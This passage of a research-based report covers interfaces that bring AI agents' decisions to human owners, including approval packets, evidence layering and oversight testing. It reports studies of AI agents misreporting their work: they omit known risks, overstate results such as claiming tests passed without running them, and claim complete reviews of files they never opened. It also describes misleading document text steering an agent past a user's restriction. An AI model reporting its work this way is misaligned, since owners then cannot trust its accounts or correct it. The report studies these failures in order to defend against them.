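**Answers apply to only one version of a packet.** If an owner approves an upgrade to version 1.1 and the agent then changes the proposal to version 2.0, the row may look much the same, but the owner never approved the new proposal. To keep old answers from being applied to a changed packet, Pant's software calculates a digest, a short code derived from the packet's full contents. Changing a label, an option or a consequence changes the digest. The summary includes the digest, and a separate program rejects the answers if that digest doesn't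 match the packet on file.

Because the digest covers the whole packet, correcting a spelling mistake in one row invalidates the answers to all the others. Giving each row its own digest would avoid that but could miss a change in one row that affects a decision in another. Neither method protects evidence on an outside web page, which can change while its link stays the same, so the packet's maker has to save a copy. The digest also can't prove who gave the answers.

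### Seeing the recommendation first

An owner who opens Pant's packet sees the recommendation before forming a view. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) calls this an AI-first workflow. In a human-first workflow, people record a provisional answer before they see the AI's.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, compared people who made a judgment before seeing an AI's assessment with people who saw the assessment first. In their first experiment, 150 people read witness statements in three criminal cases and judged how likely each defendant was to be guilty. A supposed AI system gave its own assessment, which contradicted the statements in the last case. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the assessment, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw it first. Seeing the assessment first helped in the other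 two cases, where the AI was right. Of the people who saw it first, 63.2% judged both cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who judged before seeing it.

The people who had judged first then saw the AI's wrong assessment and could confirm or change their answer. Only 43.2% gave the right final answer, not reliably more than the 34.2% in the other group at the same step. Judging first therefore helped people assess the case, but much of the benefit disappeared once they saw the AI's mistake. A packet that uses this order should keep both answers so that the owner or a colleague can recheck rows where the owner switched.

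Experts may hold on to their first answers more firmly. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists examine 40 X-rays with an AI tool. Those who gave a provisional diagnosis first took about as long as the others, but they rarely changed their minds and agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so seeing its answers first brought a marginal gain. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathology experts moved moderately towards an AI's advice, and further under time pressure. An owner hurrying through a packet may also be easier to sway.

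A recommendation can also change the kind of mistakes people make without changing how many they make. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether sets of words contained a particular theme. The researchers used two measures from signal detection theory. If *H* is the share of real themes that a person finds, *F* is the share of absent themes that the person wrongly reports, and *Z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve, then

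sensitivity d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)].

Suppose one person reports a theme in 60% of the sets that contain it and 10% of the sets that don't, while another reports it in 90% and 40%, respectively. If half the sets contain the theme, both people are right 75% of the time, and both have a sensitivity of about 1.5. But the first has a threshold of about +0.5 and the second about −0.5, because the second says "yes" on much weaker evidence.

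The shift in the experiment was smaller than in this example. A plain recommendation lowered the threshold by 0.19 from a baseline of 1.16, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly. People who could explore the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same threshold as those without AI, but took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those with a plain recommendation. If owners react the same way, recommendations to approve will lead to more wrong approvals and fewer wrong refusals, which is a bad trade when the approval would delete something.

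Showing the reasoning behind a recommendation can also lead people to make less use of information the AI lacks. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people predicted which job candidates an employer would hire, first alone and then with an AI's recommendation. Halfway through, they began to receive a rating of each candidate's personality fit, which the researchers told them the AI didn't have. The rating raised their accuracy by 18.2 percentage points when the AI gave only its recommendation, 16.2 points when it also showed brief reasoning, and 15.0 points when it showed long reasoning.

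The differences are small, and the task was artificial. But owners are often in the same position as the participants, because an item may reach them when they know something the agent doesn't. Telling participants what the AI lacked didn't prevent the effect, so the repaired row's disclosure about the brochure may not be enough. It might work better to first ask the owner whether anyone still hands out the brochure, then show the recommendation.

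The order of the evidence and the agent's account of it may matter too. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people rated four products after reading customer reviews and an AI summary in one order or the other. Whichever they read first anchored their opinions. Reading the reviews second could shift an opinion based on the summary, but reading the summary second couldn't shift one based on the reviews. Participants often underestimated how much the summary had influenced them. The purchases were hypothetical, but placing the evidence above the recommendation takes a designer almost no effort.

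For most rows, showing the recommendation at once seems reasonable, because it saves time and the agent will often be right. Hiding it until the owner has answered makes more sense for the few rows where a mistake would be serious and the answer depends on what the owner knows. None of these experiments used a packet of decisions from an agent, so this division is a judgment about where the extra effort is likely to help.

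### Aporia

Pant's packet presents choices that come up during or after an agent's work. Aporia, an experimental coding assistant, asks programmers for design decisions before the agent writes the code. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* bases the tool's structure on Questions, Options, Criteria, a method for recording design decisions. Each question identifies an issue, the options are possible answers, and the criteria are grounds for choosing between them.

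For example, a programmer wants to restrict who can see the details of conference submissions. Aporia displays the question "Should reviewer identities be hidden from authors?" The options are yes and no, with space for a comment. The criteria are an argument for each answer and links to the relevant code. The programmer answers yes and adds that reviewers shouldn't see authors' names either.

The answer goes into the Decision Bank, a lasting list where the programmer can change or withdraw decisions and add ones Aporia didn't ask about. Aporia also writes tests for each decision to check that the finished program follows it.

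Aporia shows five questions at a time because, in early trials, longer lists overwhelmed people and shorter ones left them waiting. Its designers also replaced written answers with yes or no to make answering easier. A yes is clear enough when the question states the outcome, so this format can still meet Pant's preference for options that describe outcomes. The weakness of yes-or-no questions is that nobody may think of a third option. In the example, the idea of hiding names in both directions came from the programmer's comment.

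To test Aporia, the researchers recruited 14 programmers: eight students and six professional engineers. Each participant spent 25 minutes on one task with Aporia and 25 minutes on another with Claude Code, in a balanced order. Both tools used the same model. Afterwards, participants described the rules the program followed, without access to the program, and the researchers compared those descriptions with the code.

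| Result | Claude Code | Aporia |
|---|---|---|
| Described rules that the code contradicted | 12.1% | 4.7% |
| Described rules that the code followed | 88% | 94% |
| Rules in the code that participants didn't mention, on average | 2.57 | 1.71 |
| Mental demand | 2.43 | 2.50 |
| Effort | 2.14 | 1.86 |
| Frustration | 1.43 | 1.79 |

Participants made 2.99 times as many decisions with Aporia, partly because the researchers counted every answered question as a decision, however little thought went into it. One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions. The same person decided to exclude reviewers who had mentored or funded an author, although the program had no data on mentoring or funding.

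The comparison with the code is better evidence, because clicking yes without thinking wouldn't help people describe their program correctly. But it rests on few errors. Each person described about eleven rules per task, so the percentages amount to roughly 7 errors with Aporia and 18 with Claude Code. After adjusting for the task and its order, the researchers estimate that errors were 79% less likely with Aporia, while the unadjusted averages give a reduction of 61%. The result suggests that people understood their programs better with Aporia, but it isn't evidence that the programs were better.

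The researchers found no significant difference in workload on any of the five NASA-TLX scales they compared, though with 14 participants they could easily have missed a modest one. Participants made many more decisions without a clear increase in effort, possibly because recognising a good question is easier than thinking of one.

Participants used the tests less than the Decision Bank and rated them less useful, at an average of 3.3 out of 5 compared with 4.4. Most said they didn't always engage with the tests, and some used the test names as a list of things to try by hand. This suggests that owners will use a short list of past decisions in a packet, which they can skim, more than they will use detailed checks.

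Participants said they would prefer Aporia for critical work or when they were unsure what they wanted, and an ordinary agent for small edits. Three had trouble changing direction partway through a task. The researchers chose tasks with many open choices, and they don't claim the method suits bug fixes or other well-defined jobs.

### Packet, inbox or chat

A packet is one of several ways to put decisions in front of an owner.

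| | Packet | Inbox | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the owner sees | Related decisions on one page | A queue of separate requests | Questions within a conversation |
| When it fits | Several choices share a context and can wait | Requests are unrelated, arrive at different times or go to different people | There are few questions, or one answer leads to the next question |
| Main weakness | Early questions wait for later ones, and the page can't answer the owner's questions | The owner may have to recover the context for every request | Questions and answers are easy to lose |

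LangChain first had its agents send requests through Slack because its staff already used it. Chase found that unanswered notifications piled up and were easy to lose track of. The company then moved the requests to an "Agent Inbox", modelled partly on email and customer-support software, which shows every open request in one place. This makes forgotten requests easier to find, but it doesn't group related ones together.

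An inbox is better for decisions with a deadline. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, covers requests that stop an agent until someone answers. It recommends showing reviewers the agent's reasoning, its sources and the possible consequences, much as Pant's rows do. It also recommends a time limit, after which the software passes the request to someone else or defaults to a safe outcome, usually blocking the action. The log should record who decided and when. An organisation that has to prove who approved a payment needs that log, and Pant's packet can't replace it because the packet doesn't verify who is answering.

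Chat is enough for a few simple questions. At the two minutes per visit assumed earlier, asking three questions together would save the owner four minutes, but reading a packet's introduction and glossary could take up much of that time. The agent can save the same four minutes by putting all three questions in one chat message. Pant also considers a conversation sufficient for three ordinary questions, and the page generator normally requires at least five rows.

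Chat also lets the owner ask questions. For the broken brochure address, the owner might want to know how many of the August visits came from the college's own staff, and the row's three buttons give no way to ask. When neither the buttons nor the note can express a choice, Pant advises taking that row out of the packet and discussing it.

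## Completeness and the evidence behind a summary

The repaired row about the college's brochure included one thing the agent hadn't managed to find out: whether anyone still hands the brochure out. Without that line, the row would have looked just as finished. Owners can judge what is on a page, but they can't see what is missing from it. A packet has to meet three standards to be complete:

- **Complete items:** it contains every choice that needs the owner.
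- **Complete facts:** each row contains every fact that could change the owner's choice.
- **Disclosed gaps:** it lists whatever the agent did not search, find or check.

A packet can meet any one of these and fail the other two. Suppose an agent goes through a college's 40 supplier contracts to find those that renew next month. The cleaning, printing and catering contracts need a decision. The cleaning contract's price will rise by 12% on renewal. The agent couldn't read six of the other files because they were poor scans.

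| What the packet contains | Complete items | Complete facts | Disclosed gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three contracts, but neither the price rise nor the unread scans | Yes | No | No |
| Cleaning and printing only, with the price rise but not the unread scans | No | Yes | No |
| Cleaning and printing only, without the price rise, plus a note that nobody has read six scans | No | No | Yes |

The last packet is the least useful for making a decision, but it is the only one that gives the owner a reason to look further, because the other two look complete.

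The three failures also have different causes, so good results on one standard are little reassurance about the others. An item is left out when the filter misses it, a fact usually disappears when the agent writes the row, and a gap stays hidden when nobody compares the agent's account with a record of what it opened.

### An assumption that changes the answer

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people easily miss an important fact. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who knew something about agents. All three used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface for an agent that works in a web browser, and the last tested an interface that lists assumptions.

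In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once and checked the results with the ordinary display, which lists every step along with summaries and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times a year. Of the twelve attempts that produced an answer, ten were wrong.

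The agent's most common fault was guessing the youth price, which it did in six attempts because it couldn't find the real one. Three participants noticed, but none of them got to the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed that, one because the interface prompted them about it and the other because they happened to be watching.

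The second assumption could make the advice wrong for a family from Seattle, even if every calculation in the agent's answer is correct. Suppose three family members pay, so four visits take 12 daily tickets, and the passes save $50 at the ordinary price. If residents get $5 off each daily ticket but nothing off the passes, the daily tickets cost $60 less in total, making the passes $10 more expensive.

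How some facts should affect a choice depends on what the owner wants. For example, ticket prices at the aquarium varied by day, and the three participants who noticed proposed different calculations: the average price, the highest price, or weekend prices only. A row could give the agent's assumption and the result under one alternative, which takes less room than listing the agent's steps.

### Flowchart, citation and specification

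For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand to help people decide whether a finished answer was right. The flowchart showed the agent's main steps as boxes joined by arrows. The citation design explained the answer in a short text with underlined phrases, each of which opened a supporting screenshot when clicked. The specification gave a checklist of requirements the answer had to meet, followed by a list of the agent's assumptions.

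Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged three answers with each design. Two of the three answers were wrong. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments of wrong answers | 9 of 23 | 12 of 23 | 15 of 23 |
| Correct judgments of right answers | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
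| Average time per answer | 391 seconds | 390 seconds | 525 seconds |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy, because the steps can look sensible even when the agent carried one out badly. The specification directed attention to the result instead, but participants took longest with it, and they went back to the full record most often because they felt they had lost the context. Each design was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the differences.

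One participant ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent could not find. The participant thought the other two designs conveyed confidence in the result "when there really wasn't any."

### The final interface and its effect sizes

The third study tested a combined design on 12 new people. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the outcome was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the participant to the relevant part of the record. Each participant judged four answers with this interface and four with a version of the ordinary display, in a balanced order. Half of the answers were wrong.

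The researchers reported the differences as effect sizes. The one they used, Hedges' *g*, measures the gap between two averages in units of the spread among individual results:

g = (new average − old average) ÷ standard deviation × a small-sample correction.

When people correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took an average of 229.6 seconds with the new interface and 270.8 with the old one. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so they were faster with the new interface by about 0.67 standard deviations, or 0.65 after correction. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

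| Outcome | Old display | New interface | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time, when people correctly rejected a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence (1–7), all answers | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence (1–7), when people accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

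These intervals are so wide that the true effect on the time to find an error could be anything from a very large saving to a slight delay. Only the last interval excludes zero, and only barely. The rows for particular kinds of judgment also compare groups defined by how people answered, so the balanced design doesn't fully protect those comparisons.

The published averages imply that people rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface and accepted the other 11. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from the right answers, two of which people had wrongly rejected with the old display. In this study, the new interface didn't help people catch more errors, and they were more confident about the ones they missed.

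The ticks may be partly responsible, because the researchers marked requirements according to the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met one, the participant saw a green tick. Participants also had no good way to judge what the agent had left out. One said they could check particular facts but not whether the search had been complete.

### The same facts in a different arrangement

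Sometimes the record contains every fact the owner needs, but the facts are spread across several steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies approvals where the requested step looks harmless and only the earlier steps show that it isn't. For example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Later the agent asks to send the auditor a file. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, but the agent built the file from raw invoice rows several steps earlier. Misleading text in a document the agent reads can cause a deviation like this.

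The researchers designed an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, on four principles:

1. Repeat the user's original restriction word for word.
2. Show the exact tool, file and recipient, taken from the system's records and not from the agent's description.
3. Combine the pending action and the relevant history into one statement of the consequence.
4. Link each statement to the recorded events behind it, and show missing evidence as missing.

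In the invoice example, the screen shows that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approving would send it to the auditor. This isn't labeled as a violation, so the user still has to compare it with the restriction.

Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, tested four interfaces, 20 people on each. Each person made 12 decisions, 960 in total, and half of the requests broke the user's restriction. The first interface, a plain prompt, briefly described the action. The second added the exact details of the tool call. The third also showed the original restriction and a full log in time order. The fourth, the ledger, contained the same facts as the log in a different arrangement.

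| | Plain prompt | With exact details | Full log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Comprehension questions answered correctly | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload (Raw TLX) | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |
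| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.187 | 0.164 | 0.143 |

Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came with the extra information. The log and the ledger gave people identical facts, so any difference in unsafe approvals between them has to come from the arrangement or from chance. If the ledger had also displayed a warning or an extra fact, nobody could have said which change helped. A designer needs to know whether information or arrangement helped to decide whether to collect more evidence or present the same evidence better.

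People approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the ledger and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right, runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. The result favours the ledger, but the difference could plausibly be due to chance.

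The ledger did not help when a request's danger depended on a chain of earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with each interface. One sentence may be too short to explain how a file passed through several others. Half of all the requests were unsafe, whereas in ordinary work most requests are safe and approval fatigue is more likely.

### Confidence and the Brier score

The Brier score measures how well people's confidence matches their results. It is the average, over all decisions, of the squared difference between the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and the result, which is 1 if the decision was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. Someone who is 90% sure scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong. Someone who always reports 50% scores 0.25 whether right or wrong.

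The Brier score penalises the pattern in the Magentic-UI study, where people felt surer about answers they should have rejected. In the ledger study it fell from 0.164 to 0.143, which Hossain and colleagues describe as better calibration. But the score also improves when people make more correct decisions, and overall accuracy was 77.5% with the log and 80.8% with the ledger. If everyone had always reported their group's accuracy as their confidence, the scores would have been 0.174 and 0.155. That difference of 0.019 is almost as large as the observed 0.021, so the result is weak evidence that people became better judges of their own certainty.

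### Where the ledger gets its facts

The participants saw correct statements of the consequences. In a working product, software has to produce those statements, and a wrong one could mislead people as much as a green tick beside an unmet requirement.

The ledger's software logs each tool call with its arguments and effects, and never reads the agent's explanation of its work. It also tracks which files the agent used to make others. Each new file inherits the full history of its sources, even if the agent copied only part of them. Before a step with outside consequences, the software's monitor compares the combined effect with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown".

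In tests without human reviewers, the monitor caught 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It also raised five false alarms on 120 legitimate actions. When Hossain and colleagues removed part of the record, the monitor caught 51 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 69. The value of an independent record therefore depends on how much it covers. If an agent can act through a tool that the recorder doesn't cover, the consequence will be missing from the owner's screen.

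Software can disclose a gap in the record by keeping "unknown" separate from "allowed". Hossain and colleagues blocked both violations and unknowns in their tests, but suggest sending the unknowns to a person with an explanation of what is missing. That seems better when records are incomplete, since blocking every unknown in that case cut the share of legitimate tasks the agents completed to 76.7%.

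### What agents leave out of their reports

Most summaries have a weaker source than the ledger, because the agent that did the work also writes the account of it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final messages with the logs of their tool calls in 5,851 real coding sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median final message made four claims. On average, a final message referred to 9.4% of the session's actions.

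A report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log, so this figure alone isn't a criticism. It is more worrying that an owner couldn't treat a thin report as a warning sign, because reports left out only about 1.6 percentage points more in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. When the agent had departed from the original plan, its report also tended to drift back towards that plan, at least in the order of actions it implied. An owner may then read an account closer to what the agent intended than to what it did.

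To measure whether the missing material matters, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, gave a language model different parts of the record from 37 programming tasks and asked it 4,799 questions about what had happened. It answered 92.7% correctly with the full record, 73.6% with everything visible in the terminal (the text window where the agent works), and 52.0% with the agent's reports alone. Even for the 30 repairs that passed hidden tests, accuracy was 34.8 points lower with the reports alone than with the full record.

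In one case, an agent working on Django, a framework for building websites, found a risk in its own repair. With certain customised user accounts, someone who changed their password and then visited from another device could get a server error instead of a normal logout. The agent left this condition out of its reports, though a maintainer deciding whether to release the repair would surely want to know about it.

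Two people classified a sample of the missing facts and attributed 55% and 59% of the gap to things the reports mentioned in too little detail, rather than left out entirely. Adding a bare mention of such a fact didn't improve the model's answers. Adding the supporting evidence raised its score by about 19 points over the bare mention, although the researchers had the correct answers in front of them when they chose the evidence. A row that includes the words "compatibility risk" may therefore still lack the detail the owner needs.

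Length doesn't explain the whole gap either. Rewriting the reports at about the same length, but with access to the full record, raised the score by roughly eight points. The reader in these experiments was a model, and models also wrote the questions. But Xu and colleagues found a gap of 36.1 points on a sample of questions that two models independently rated as relevant to a supervisor's decisions, so the missing facts weren't all trivial.

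### What agents overstate

A report can also contain false claims. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports against the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%). Their sample comes from the same public collection of coding sessions as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's, so the two studies aren't independent evidence about agents in general.

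The researchers also sorted 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after a user objected. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. Agents did not usually invent results outright. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place, so the requested change never arrived. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the health check was for the previous version.

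An owner who opened the evidence in either case would have found real tests and a real health check, but they didn't support the claims. Similarly, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that how often chatbots cited sources didn't predict their accuracy. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of answers and was right in 85.0%, while Gemini 3 Pro cited them in 84.7% and was right in 93.7%. A link beside every statement in a packet is useful only if a person or program checks that the source supports the statement.

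Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest treating claims about actions and claims about outcomes differently. A claim such as "posted the review" can link to the command that posted it. A claim such as "all tests pass" needs a link to the command that ran the tests, and an interface could flag the claim if the log contains no such command. In one session they examined, the agent claimed that all tests passed, but it had searched the test files without running them.

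Software can do some of this checking, but the quality varies widely. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim with the record, using their list of common overstatements. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model caught 60% when given only a general request to look for unfaithful claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that their checking model marked 67% of a sample of claims as supported, while a person marked only 36% of the same claims as supported. They reported the failure and drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts.

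### Claims of a complete review

Undisclosed gaps are the easiest failure to measure, because a log shows which files an agent opened. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on twelve models to review sets of files, for example to audit a billing service for security problems. Each set contained one to four planted defects and was small enough for every model to process at once. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent saw even one line unique to that file.

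| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and disclosed it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a full review | 409 | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, they either claimed to have covered everything or did not mention the gap. Requiring agents to share the work with helper agents led them to open more files, but when a review was still incomplete, they failed to disclose it at least 83% of the time.

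The table also shows the difference between listing every item and disclosing gaps. The agents that admitted their reviews were incomplete missed the largest share of defects, but their owners would have known to keep looking. The agents that opened every file still missed about a third of the defects, so a true statement that "all files were opened" doesn't guarantee that the list of problems is complete. Agents can also open a file without reading all of it, and only 19.3% of runs covered every line.

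Smyth and colleagues designed the jobs to be long and demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates shouldn't be taken as typical of everyday work. The models were current in mid-2026, and newer ones may do better. Whatever the rate, a program can remedy the problem by comparing the list of files the owner asked about with the log and writing "34 of 40 contracts opened" into the packet, without asking the agent.

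### Finding what is missing

No comparable program exists for missing facts. An omission, unlike a false claim, leaves nothing in the summary to check against the record. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, tried an indirect method. They changed one fact in the source text, left the summary alone, and measured how much this lowered the probability a language model assigned to the summary. The probability should fall if the summary contains the fact and change little if it doesn't.

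The idea is sound, but rewording the source without changing its meaning also affects the likelihood. After the researchers adjusted for that, the method correctly ranked the covered and omitted facts in only about 59% to 62% of 80 matched pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

*OmitEHR* (2026) looks for omissions in summaries of hospital records by judging separately whether a fact belongs in the summary and whether it is there. It learns to make the first judgment from doctors' past summaries. The same division suits decision packets, where the first judgment would be whether a fact could change the owner's choice. But few owners have a stock of old packets that a system could learn from, and what matters differs from one decision to the next.

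Asking owners whether they like the summaries won't show whether they are complete. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) warns that overall preference ratings can favour fluent summaries written by models even when they leave out too much. An owner who has read only the summary is even less likely to notice the omissions.

### Displaying the record in layers

A packet can't include the full record on every row, and a bare conclusion gives the owner nothing to check. The usual compromise is a layered display, which starts with the conclusion and lets the reader open more detail when they want it. The row for the cleaning contract might have four layers:

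| Layer | Contents |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | The agent recommends asking for a new quote before renewing. It has not checked what other companies charge. |
| Consequence | Renewing raises the price by 12%. If nobody renews or replaces the contract, cleaning stops at the end of the month. |
| Evidence | The renewal clause and the latest invoice, with the relevant lines highlighted |
| Full record | Every file the agent opened and every search it ran, with times |

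Participants in the Magentic-UI studies asked for an overview with a way to reach the details. A packet that has both can serve an owner in a hurry and a colleague who later has to investigate a mistake.

One objection is that people seldom open the lower layers. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that in March 2025 people clicked a cited source in 1% of visits to Google pages with an AI-written overview. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found somewhat more checking in AI chat systems. ChatGPT had the highest rates, with people pointing at about 22% of references and clicking about 12%. Users were satisfied even with systems whose references were less accurate.

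A study of coding agents found a similar tendency, although an owner who will answer for the result has more at stake than someone looking up a fact. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) gave eight developers a map of their project that highlighted the parts an agent had just changed and showed more detail on request. The agent's work produced 19 updates naming affected parts. Before their next request, the developers opened an affected part after six of those updates and used search to look one up after three more. All eight said they had accepted at least some changes without really checking them. They had ready-made tests to rely on, which may have made a closer look seem unnecessary.

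Part of the problem is the effort of opening a layer. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports that in early trials of an interface that exposes manipulative tactics in chatbots, people rarely used a permanent panel of details because it held too much. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) instead lets readers open the evidence in small steps, expanding a citation into an excerpt and then expanding the sources that excerpt cites, all in the same place. In a lab study, participants used every step and wrote substantially better corrections of AI-generated claims, with about as much effort as in a system for chatting with research papers.

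Getting people to look at evidence doesn't guarantee that they will use it. In *Seeing to Think?* (2026), people writing essays with a chatbot explored sources much more when the sources were in a sidebar or at the foot of the answer than when they had to hover or expand a section. Yet all four groups averaged between 5.4 and 5.5 citations per essay.

Designers should assume that many owners will read only the top of each row. The first two layers therefore have to include any fact that could change the choice and anything the agent failed to check. The lower layers are still worth building for owners who have doubts and colleagues who have to trace errors.

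A few gaps are serious enough that the interface should make sure the owner sees them. The chatbot interface showed everyone one disclosure, after they had had time to read the message it concerned, and made later explanations optional. The contract packet could likewise show the note about its six unread scans after the owner has read the rows but before the answers go back to the agent.

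## Testing a triage interface with real users

A triage interface, which sorts an agent's output for its owner, can let a bad proposal through if the filter leaves it off the list or if the owner sees it and accepts it. Testers who measure only one of these failures can easily choose the wrong interface.

Suppose an agent makes 40 proposals that need the owner, 10 of them bad and 30 sound, and anything the filter leaves out goes ahead. Three packets might produce these invented results:

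| | Terse packet | Plain packet | Alarming packet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad proposals the filter left out | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Bad proposals the owner saw and accepted | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Bad proposals that went ahead | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Sound proposals the owner refused | 1 | 2 | 12 |

Owners accepted none of the bad proposals they saw in the terse packet, but six others went ahead because the filter had hidden them. The alarming packet, which puts a red warning on every row, let the fewest bad proposals through, but owners refused 12 sound ones. The plain packet is probably the best of the three, though it isn't the outright best on any measure.

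Testers should report both misses and false alarms for the filter, and both wrong acceptances and wrong refusals for the owner. Hossain and colleagues reported both of the owner's errors because a reviewer who refused everything would have had a perfect score if only wrong acceptances counted.

Error counts don't show why an owner made a mistake or how much time and effort the decisions took, so a test needs several other measures, though each of these can also mislead.

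| Measure | How to take it | What a good score can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Ask what will happen, with the screen closed | The owner understands the rows but not what is missing |
| Confidence against accuracy | Ask for a rating after each decision | The owner is rightly unsure and still often wrong |
| Time | Run the clock from when the owner leaves other work until they resume it | The owner is fast because they check nothing |
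| Workload | NASA-TLX, scale by scale | The owner approves without reading |
| Later reversals | Count decisions the owner changes within, say, 30 days | Nobody has looked at the decisions again |

Testers also need to record the reason for each reversal, because not every reversal reveals an error. An owner who restores a web page because the agent misdescribed it has found an error, but the owner might also restore it because the college has revived the course.

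The agent's own accuracy can't replace these measures either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one system needed humans to review 39.2% of its work, and the other needed them to review 29.6%.

### Feeling careful and being careful

People's own ratings are the easiest data to collect, but they can be badly wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six small programming tasks each. A coding agent wrote the first solution to each task. Two solutions were correct, two failed the automatic checks, and two passed the checks but contained a silent defect.

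Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was nearly the same whether or not they had fixed the defect.

Time was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on the repair, but a tester who saw only the times might have taken the shorter ones as a sign of efficiency.

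Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish perceived oversight (how careful people think they were), behavioural oversight (what they did to check) and effective oversight (whether they dealt with the defect). Behaviour is hard to interpret. Participants who fixed a defect spent 62% of the task not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, so counting keystrokes would make careful readers look idle. Eye movements and heart measurements were not reliable signs of effective oversight either.

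One self-rating, thoroughness, did help. People were more likely to have caught the defect when they rated themselves as more thorough than usual. The rating didn't distinguish one person from another, so testers can use it to find an owner's weaker decisions but not to rank owners.

Users' sense of control is a poor measure for the same reason. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan found high ratings of control in all three groups, even though the group that wrote rules blocked fewer unwanted actions. The interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested raised people's confidence without meaningfully improving their accuracy.

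### Establishing which items needed the owner

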